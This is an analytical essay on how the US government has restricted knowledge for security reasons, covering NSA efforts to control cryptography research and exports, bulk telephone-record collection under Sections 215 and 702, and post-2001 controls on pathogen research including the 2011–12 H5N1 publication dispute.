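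The officials who request a secrecy order may know little about the invention. Landau (1988), in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, describes how Shamir and two Israeli colleagues invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on the invention at the Army's request. The three had done the work in Israel with Israeli money and had lectured on it in several countries the previous summer. The government soon withdrew the order, apparently after the NSA quietly intervened on the researchers' side.

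*Invention Secrecy Activity*, which Aftergood compiled from Patent Office data, shows 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, up from 5,915 in 2020. A patent attorney's talk, *Your patent sucks*, puts the latest total at 6,543, with 18 orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. Most orders cover work that the government did or paid for. Of the 674 orders that the office imposed from 2020 to 2024, 76 were on private inventors, and the NSA requested only two. The government still uses the Act heavily, but no longer much against cryptographers.

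### Inman's case for restraint

Inman took over the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. His argument drew on the Second World War. The historian David Kahn recounted in Foreign Affairs (1979) that decoded German messages helped an American army repel an attack with few losses and led Allied bombers to the rocket research centre at Peenemünde. Such successes last only while the other side trusts its codes. A published paper might give a foreign government a cipher that the NSA could not break, or alert it to a weakness in the one it already used.

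Publication could also endanger American codes, which the government could not change quickly. Wallerstein notes that some equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the war, and that the NSA was designing machines to last until 2030. The agency could hardly prove any of this in public, because naming a country whose messages it read would end its access to them. Inman at first saw little public benefit to weigh against these risks. He recalled that the only people buying encryption, apart from governments, were drug dealers. If so, restraint could prevent an irreversible loss while depriving the public of almost nothing.

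The last step of the argument was the weakest. Inman visited universities and companies in California and found researchers designing protection for commercial computers, a need his agency had not noticed. Davida argued that spying on private companies was the greater danger to the country. Officials themselves feared that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with data, and strong commercial encryption was one of the best defences against such tampering.

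Inman later judged that the damage had been smaller than he feared, because foreigners adopted the new methods slowly. In 2014 he told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now ask how quickly researchers could make their systems available to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. Few people were better placed to know what the NSA had lost, though his change of mind decades later does not prove that his original caution was unreasonable.

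### Voluntary review, 1981

Inman's proposed law was "dead on arrival", in the words of the NSA's history, because Congress and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over trade and research. In securitization terms, Inman had made a securitizing move and his audience had rejected it. He then asked the universities for a compromise. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents them, formed a nine-member group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

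The group considered compulsory prepublication review by the NSA. It rejected the idea partly because its members had not sought security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who objected could go to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to accept the result. Only Davida dissented, fearing that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

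By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. Dangerous results may have been rare, or researchers who had them may not have submitted them. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach the public before NSA reviewers had finished with it, and expected that risk to grow as more researchers entered the field.

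The review scheme suited a small field. According to Wallerstein, a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and only one agency had the skill to read them. Computer networks then created a large industry around encryption. After about a decade the review "fell apart", as Inman put it, because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. The compulsory system that Davida had feared did not follow.

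The NSA had more success with research money and technical standards. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment. In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing work proposed by Adleman and Rivest could harm national security, and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared that his results would end up classified. The NSF funded both men, but required Adleman to hold back potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189 made it general policy to leave unclassified basic research unrestricted.

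The agency also influenced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 and banks used widely. The NSA wanted IBM, the designer, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so the final version was 256 times easier to search than a 64-bit one. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the NSA had weakened the standard. He later said the agency had wanted protection strong enough to stop a company's competitors but not a government with a serious codebreaking effort. The NSA also helped IBM strengthen the cipher against subtler attacks.

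### Encryption as a munition

Export control restrained cryptography far more than prepublication review had. The State Department listed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA reviewed their applications. From 1992 they could easily export software with 40-bit keys. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they also sold the weak one in the United States, where the law allowed encryption of any strength. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a message encrypted with the 40-bit export version of Netscape's browser.

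*The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) contains the agency's written defence of export controls on cryptography. The NSA said it approved more than 90% of the licence applications for cryptographic products that the State Department sent it, and knew of no American firm that the rules had stopped from using strong encryption in the United States. The approval rate does not show the full effect of the controls, because it leaves out products that companies weakened in advance or never tried to export.

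By then the FBI had warned of a different threat. Its director told Congress in April 1992 that police might lose the ability to carry out court-approved wiretaps. In April 1993 the Clinton administration responded by announcing the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, the government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip and contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's key.

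The chip was voluntary, and few people outside the government bought it. Foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose encryption keys were held by the US government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the checksum protecting the block of data was only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted a false one, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The two parties could then use the NSA's strong cipher without the police being able to decrypt their conversation.

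Software was even harder to control. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and peace activist, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile MIT's press had published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. The State Department likewise allowed anyone to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, but required a licence to export a disk containing the book's code.

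Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged this system in court after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. His 1995 lawsuit called the licensing rules an "impermissible prior restraint on speech", according to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. A federal judge agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, since programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and then found the rules unconstitutional. The government replied that it was regulating what code does, not the ideas in it. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein two to one, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. In a separate case in 2000, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

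### The relaxations of 1996 and 2000

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the whole subject. Its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harm to police and intelligence work. It recommended that no law restrict encryption within the United States and that the government gradually relax export controls, starting with products that used DES. It advised against pushing key escrow on the public before anyone had much experience with it.

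Most of the committee's members received classified briefings. They still concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without secret information. This weakened the claim that outsiders would agree with the NSA if they knew what it knew, a claim that the 1981 group had been unable to check.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export rules. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in "key recovery", a version of escrow in which private firms could hold the spare keys. The administration dropped this requirement in 1998. That same year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

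New rules in January 2000 let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could publish source code online once they had notified the government. Sales to a few embargoed countries remained illegal.

### Why the government retreated

The court rulings probably explain why the government treated source code differently, since Bernstein's case was about source code. They cannot explain why it also freed finished products from export controls, because the 1999 opinion did not cover those products. The flaw Blaze discovered discredited Clipper, but the administration went on promoting spare keys for another four years.

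Foreign supply mattered more. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, which American controls could not keep from foreign buyers. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) argues that export controls have worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. Still, the export limits had kept strong encryption out of many mass-market American products for most of a decade, which had some value to the NSA.

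Commercial pressure seems to have been the main reason the export controls were relaxed, and the industry's best argument was that foreign companies already supplied encryption. Software companies were losing sales to these rivals, and banks and online shops needed customers to trust the internet. In 1994, after lobbying by the NSA, the House Intelligence Committee voted unanimously to strip a measure loosening the controls from a trade bill. By 1999, more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to remove most of them. Little had happened in those five years to reduce the harm that looser controls would do to codebreaking, but the industry had become much larger and more powerful. Civilian nuclear power had opened up in the 1950s for a similar reason.

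### Desecuritization or a change of method

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showed that the agency was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly influencing the design of commercial products. Suspicion centred on a random number generator that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had approved in 2006. Encryption keys are safe only if nobody can guess the random numbers used to make them. This generator used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and whoever chose the points could keep a secret number linking them. With that number and a short sample of output, an eavesdropper could predict the generator's later output. Two Microsoft researchers had described the danger in 2007.

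NIST reopened its standards for public comment. One official said that NIST had "not found anything" to indicate weaknesses, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reports prompt NIST to reopen public review of crypto standards* (2013). But NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and later withdrew it. It could not cut ties with the NSA, because the law required the two to consult. In 2017, expert delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel suspected that the NSA was promoting two new ciphers because it could break them, and made the agency drop all but the strongest versions, The Japan Times (2017) reported.

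The NSA's attitude to public encryption in these years was mixed. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how it helped to secure American networks from the mid-1990s, even as it later promoted an algorithm that it could defeat. The publication and export of cryptography returned to ordinary politics, through open argument in Congress, the courts and the press, and the openness has lasted. Leicht thought this kind of change, called desecuritization, was impossible, but it never extended to the NSA's codebreaking mission. Once the agency could no longer restrain encryption openly, it tried to weaken some of it in secret, which left the public with less chance to object than in 1977.

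Police and governments have also repeatedly demanded access to encrypted data. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then dropped the case when another company found a way in. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest protection from British users. Cryptographers object, as they did to Clipper, that a thief or a foreign spy could use the same access. In 2024 hackers linked to China broke into American telephone networks, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. American officials then advised people to switch to encrypted messaging.

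## Collection of telephone records after 2001

The NSA also spent more than a decade collecting the telephone records of ordinary Americans. President George W. Bush authorised this without asking a court in October 2001, weeks after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. The records, called metadata, showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Officials claimed that terrorists already inside the country might be planning another mass attack and that their calls could reveal them. Until 2013, officials made this claim only to a few other officials and legislators, some telephone companies and, from 2006, the judges of a secret court.

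### How "relevant" came to mean everything

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to make a business hand over records for a terrorism or espionage investigation. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. In March 2006 Congress also required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation, as a car rental firm's file on a suspect would be.

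Two months later the court used the section to approve the NSA's collection of nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because it included records of terrorists' calls, which nobody could identify in advance and analysts could find only by searching all the records. But this argument works equally well for bank transfers, emails or any other large set of records, so the word "relevant" no longer limits what the government can collect.

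The government's privacy watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, rejected the argument in January 2014. Section 215 covered records that a business already held and that the FBI needed for a particular investigation. Under the court's orders, companies gave new records every day to the NSA rather than the FBI, with no link to any particular investigation. The board's majority wrote that the programme "bears almost no resemblance" to what the statute describes (quoted in Techdirt, 2014), but accepted that officials had acted in good faith.

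The court renewed its order about every 90 days, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining the programme's legal basis until August 2013, after the programme became public. Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The administration prepared classified briefing papers for legislators, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share the 2011 paper with other members, and many of them therefore voted without knowing what the section now allowed.

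### Three hops from a suspect

The NSA kept the records for five years. To search them, an analyst needed a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a telephone number was linked to a terrorist group. A small group of NSA officials, rather than judges, decided whether the suspicion met that standard. The analyst could then see every number in contact with the suspect's (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third).

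If each number contacts 40 others and none of the contacts overlap, the first hop reaches 40 numbers, the second 40 × 40 = 1,600 and the third 40 × 1,600 = 64,000, for a total of 65,640 numbers from a single suspect. The total grows roughly with the cube of the number of contacts, so doubling the contacts to 80 gives about 518,000. The oversight board assumed 75 contacts each and got more than 420,000. Real totals are lower when friends share contacts and higher when a number such as a bank's helpline connects thousands of strangers.

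In 2012 the NSA started its searches from 288 numbers. If each number had 40 contacts, three hops from all 288 would reach up to 18.9 million numbers. The results went into a separate database that analysts could search without needing further grounds for suspicion. President Obama removed the third hop in January 2014. At 40 contacts per number, this reduces the reach of one search from 65,640 numbers to 1,640.

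The NSA did not always follow even these rules. In 2009 it told the court that it had been checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard of suspicion.

### What the board found, and the officials' reply

After the programme became public in June 2013, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, said surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities. That figure covered both the telephone records programme and a separate programme aimed at foreigners, and he later accepted that the telephone records had been crucial in only one or two cases.

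The oversight board examined the successes that the government attributed to the telephone records. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, described the board to Congress as an independent agency within the executive branch. Its members received classified briefings but could not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, Basaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction but said that officials' public statements about the programme's role in his case did not match the classified record.

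Officials replied that counting foiled plots was the wrong test. They compared the programme to insurance and said it was useful even when a search found nothing, because investigators could rule out accomplices in the United States and work on other leads. They pointed to Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 2001 hijackers, who had telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. With a database of American calls, they argued, the NSA would have known that he was in the country. The board answered that the agencies already had enough information to look for him but had failed to share it. It added that they could have traced calls to a known number without collecting everyone's records.

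Two of the board's five members, both of whom had served in Bush's Justice Department, disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme. They gave more weight to its possible value in a future emergency. Seven years without a clear success cannot rule that out, since large attacks are rare. But the programme should be compared with ordinary court orders for a suspect's records, and a review group appointed by Obama also concluded that such orders would have produced the useful information in time. As with cryptography in 1996, outsiders who saw the secret evidence found it less persuasive than officials had implied.

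### Did people read less about terrorism?

A database that stops no attacks might still frighten people out of lawful activity. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for this on Wikipedia. Penney chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The model fits one straight line to the months before June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures began, and another to the months after:

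views = a + b × (month) + c × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + d × (months since the disclosures)

Here *c* measures any sudden drop and *d* any change in the trend.

Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. The model estimated an immediate drop of more than 30%. This drop was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had twice drawn huge numbers of readers because of fighting in Gaza. Without that article, the monthly trend also changed from a rise of about 41,000 views to a fall of about 26,000. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that June, so fear of surveillance might account for only about ten percentage points of the drop.

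Penney also tracked views of articles that were less likely to worry readers. Views of infrastructure articles fell by only 2%. Views of articles on security agencies fell by an estimated 19% in one version of the model and 7% in another, compared with 26% and 25% for the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles. The extra drop for terrorism was therefore an estimated 7 to 18 points, depending on the version.

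The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used this research when it sued the NSA over internet surveillance. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), a statistician hired by the government to respond objected that the model assumes a break in June 2013 and would attribute earlier changes to it. Of the 48 articles, 35 had their busiest month before May 2013, and the group without the Hamas article peaked in April. Views up to 2018 showed no lasting decline. Salzberg also objected that half the monthly totals lay outside the model's 95% confidence band. This criticism is weak, because such a band normally shows the uncertainty of the line and need not contain 95% of the points.

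In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) answered that the study had never assumed a peak in May and that views of single articles are too noisy to judge by eye. Views of the four articles that people in a survey had rated most sensitive all rose until June 2013 and then fell. However, those articles were on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. In April 2013 two men had bombed the Boston Marathon and a fertiliser depot had exploded in Texas, so interest in bombs would have faded by the summer even without Snowden's disclosures.

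The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to mobile phones. This shift could explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one. Other researchers found smaller or briefer effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker measured a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, and Sören Preibusch, using data from Bing, found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly".

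Judging by these studies, a modest, short-lived chilling effect is likely, but a permanent one is doubtful. None of them isolates the effect of the telephone programme, because newspapers revealed large-scale internet surveillance in the same week. The courts did not settle the question either, because they dismissed Wikimedia's case on the ground that it would have exposed state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

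### The end of bulk collection

Three months before the disclosures, a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* printed one of the secret court's orders, which Snowden had supplied. Civil liberties groups had struggled to challenge secret surveillance because they could not prove that it affected them. The American Civil Liberties Union, a customer of the company named in the order, sued within a week.

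In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges thought Congress could not have approved such a broad reading of "relevant" without an open debate. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. They also did not halt it, partly because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

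The deadline gave reformers leverage. Section 215 lapsed briefly, and on 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the section but banned bulk collection. Telephone companies would keep their own records, and with the court's approval the NSA could obtain those within two hops of a suspect. Bulk collection stopped that November.

The replacement still produced 534 million records in 2017 from only 40 targets. In 2018 the NSA deleted everything it had collected under the new system because companies had sent records it had no right to receive, and it shut the system down early the next year. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the replacement had cost about $100 million and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. One of those leads resulted in an investigation. The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make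 the authority permanent.

Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and the bill did not become law. The FBI can still use the section for investigations that began before that date. The expiry is a reversal of the kind Leicht thought impossible, although the NSA had already abandoned the programme by then and had little reason to defend it.

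### Section 702 and the 2026 lapse

The government has defended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act much harder. Since 2008 the section has let agencies make American communications companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. The court approves the general procedures once a year, and the agencies choose the targets. The number of targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to those targets, and the FBI can search the collected data for a particular American without a warrant.

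Unlike the collection of telephone records, this surveillance has had clear successes. It led investigators to Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway in 2009, and the oversight board judged it valuable in 2014. According to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

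Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 law tightened the rules for the FBI, and the bureau's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). But Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. She also objected that the law let the government demand help from a far wider range of businesses. Reporters traced that change to a dispute with a data centre. Some people now want data centres to monitor their computing customers for AI safety.

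The 2024 renewal lasted two years, and short extensions moved the deadline from April to 12 June 2026. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), many Democrats who might have supported renewal by then objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. On 5 June seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that a short extension also failed in the House on 11 June. The law expired the next day.

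Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force last until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. Companies must still comply with these orders. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would have put surveillance back on presidential authority alone, as in 2001.

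In November Republicans planned to restore the section through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to finish before the newly elected Congress met, because he expected it to pass "a very different 702". His party had just won control of both chambers. A coalition of 27 groups objected that this would avoid a debate on requiring warrants (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Supporters of the existing rules reply that the Constitution does not require a warrant for foreign intelligence searches, a position the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law defends.

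### What sunset clauses achieved

Sunset clauses did little while the telephone programme was secret, because legislators could not reconsider a power they did not know the government was using. After Snowden revealed the programme, its defenders needed a majority to renew Section 215 before the 2015 deadline, so reformers could demand changes in return for their votes. Without the deadline, reformers would have had to pass a new law against the wishes of the intelligence agencies. In July 2013, when no deadline was near, the House narrowly rejected a proposal to end bulk collection.

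Section 702 has had the same kind of deadline since 2008, but Congress mostly used the renewals to extend the programme, and in 2024 widened it. Legislators can postpone the argument with a short extension or attach the renewal to a bill that few will oppose, as they did in December 2023, when a defence bill extended the section into the following April. Expiry does not necessarily stop the surveillance either. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for a warrant rule, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. If Congress has not restored Section 702 by then, the government will generally have to show a judge probable cause for each person it wants to monitor from within the United States.

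## Restrictions on pathogen research and its publication

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. Congress responded by treating parts of microbiology as a security matter. The American government has since tightened and loosened its control over research on dangerous pathogens several times.

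### The select agent rules

A 1996 law had already required the health department to list "select agents", the microbes and toxins that could most threaten the public, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. A laboratory that held a select agent without transferring it did not have to report it. The Patriot Act of October 2001 extended the restrictions to possession. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the act made it illegal to hold any biological agent without a legitimate reason and barred "restricted persons", including people with criminal records and non-resident foreigners from designated countries, from working with select agents. In June 2002 Congress required every laboratory holding a select agent to register, and the FBI began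 checking the background of each person with access.

Some institutions gave up their pathogen stocks. Iowa State University destroyed its decades-old anthrax collection in October 2001 rather than guard it, which deprived investigators of samples that might have helped them trace the anthrax letters.

The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with a security clearance, and a ban on felons and certain foreigners would not have stopped him.

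### Effects on research

Many microbiologists expected the rules to drive people out of the field. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers, authors and collaborations between institutions in the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control.

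The field grew, with more papers appearing each year and more new authors joining, and research did not become concentrated in a few large institutions. Turnover among authors also rose, but not in the control. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola, but less common for the anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. The clearest harm was to efficiency, which CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported as follows.

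| Research subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole rise for anthrax and Ebola. If their costs would otherwise have risen by the same proportion as the control's, they rose by a further factor of about 3.7 for anthrax, (17/3) ÷ (26/17), and 1.5 for Ebola, (14/6) ÷ (26/17).

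Even these smaller figures may be too high. Dias and colleagues could not match individual grants to papers, and the rules came at the same time as a large increase in funding. Bioterrorism funding at the main federal institute for infectious diseases rose from $270 million in 2002 to at least $1.5 billion in 2003, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*. A field whose funding grows more than fivefold in a year will probably produce fewer papers per dollar whatever the rules are, because it has to build laboratories and train people first.

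Scientists' accounts suggest that the rules caused part of the loss. Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some researchers thought the paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that grant money was going to guards, cameras and walls. An Army virologist said she had got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998, whereas newcomers now waited six to nine months just to begin training.

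It is easier to add an agent to the list than to remove one. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper, notes that the government has published no criteria for removing an agent, and calls the system a "regulatory one-way street". The paper also reports that the government has changed the list's top tier only twice since creating it, adding an agent each time. This fits Leicht's view that security measures outlast their causes, although officials removed several agents from the wider list in 2012 and 2024.

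### The H5N1 papers

The select agent rules control who may handle a microbe but not what scientists may publish about it. After 2001 Congress also considered controls on publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* described options ranging from reliance on journals' own review to compulsory review by the agency that funded the work. The government chose persuasion, and in 2004 created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to advise it on research that others might misuse.

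In 2011 the board reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with US government funding, had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. Fouchier called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*.

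That December the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It mainly feared a deliberate attack, and thought the benefits for vaccines and bird monitoring did not justify that risk, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. But the board had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. The research was unclassified, and Reagan's 1985 directive left such work unrestricted, so officials could only ask the journals to withhold the details. The NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s had also depended on authors' cooperation.

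The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need should still receive the details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. No system existed for this. Someone would have had to decide which health officials, vaccine makers and scientists around the world qualified, send them the missing pages, and prevent them from passing the pages on. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that officials had worked hard to design such a system and met "all kinds of difficulties". The World Health Organization (WHO) also worried about a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu viruses in return for a share of the benefits. Countries might stop supplying samples if Americans could decide who saw the results.

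In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary two-month halt to work on making H5N1 more transmissible, according to The Scientist's *Experts Debate H5N1 Research*. The following month, 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, met at the WHO in Geneva. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reported that they agreed redacting the two H5N1 papers was "not viable" because a sharing system would be hard to set up quickly across so many national laws. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that they favoured publishing both papers in full after a longer pause.

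The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It now recommended, again unanimously, publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further revision, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012) records that the board's reasons included clearer data in the manuscripts, advice from flu specialists, unpublished epidemiological findings and security information. For example, Fouchier's revision made clear that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs CIDRAP, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

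On the first day of the March meeting, the government issued a policy requiring its agencies to look for dangerous experiments among the research they fund. It could attach conditions to grants even though it could not control finished papers. The researchers' halt lasted a year instead of two months. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes further American rules that appeared a month after the halt ended.

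The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool in export controls. It told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science* was an export of sensitive technology, which required a licence under European rules. He threatened to publish without one, then applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, argued in court that he had never needed it because the rules exempted basic scientific research. A Dutch court ruled against the centre in 2013, reasoning that the work had a practical aim. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence, so the centre had nothing to gain from a ruling. The government's power to stop publication remained unsettled, as in the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases.

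### Arguments over restriction and openness

The best argument for restriction is that publication is irreversible and the possible harm has almost no limit. If a paper helps one competent person start a pandemic, millions of people in countries that had no say could die, while withholding a few details may only delay research. Physical controls also protect less against pathogens than against nuclear weapons. Someone who knows how to build an atomic bomb still needs uranium or plutonium that few states can make, whereas a microbe reproduces itself, so lack of knowledge and skill is a larger part of the obstacle for an attacker. Publication may also encourage less careful laboratories to repeat an experiment, and one of them could have an accident.

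The first argument for openness is that the research was no longer secret. Fouchier had presented his findings at a conference, and reviewers and officials had copies of both papers. News reports had revealed that such a virus was possible, just as Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb would work. A capable state could probably repeat the research without the missing details, while people monitoring bird flu in poor countries might not get those details. Other scientists also need full results to find mistakes, and closer examination had shown that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested. More generally, two scientists cited in *Pathogen Security* argued that security rules might hinder research on vaccines and treatments, leaving society more vulnerable.

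The case for restriction seems to me stronger when it concerns doing an experiment than when it concerns publishing one.

A funder can reject a proposal before there are any results to keep secret, but by the time a journal receives a paper, many people may already know the results.

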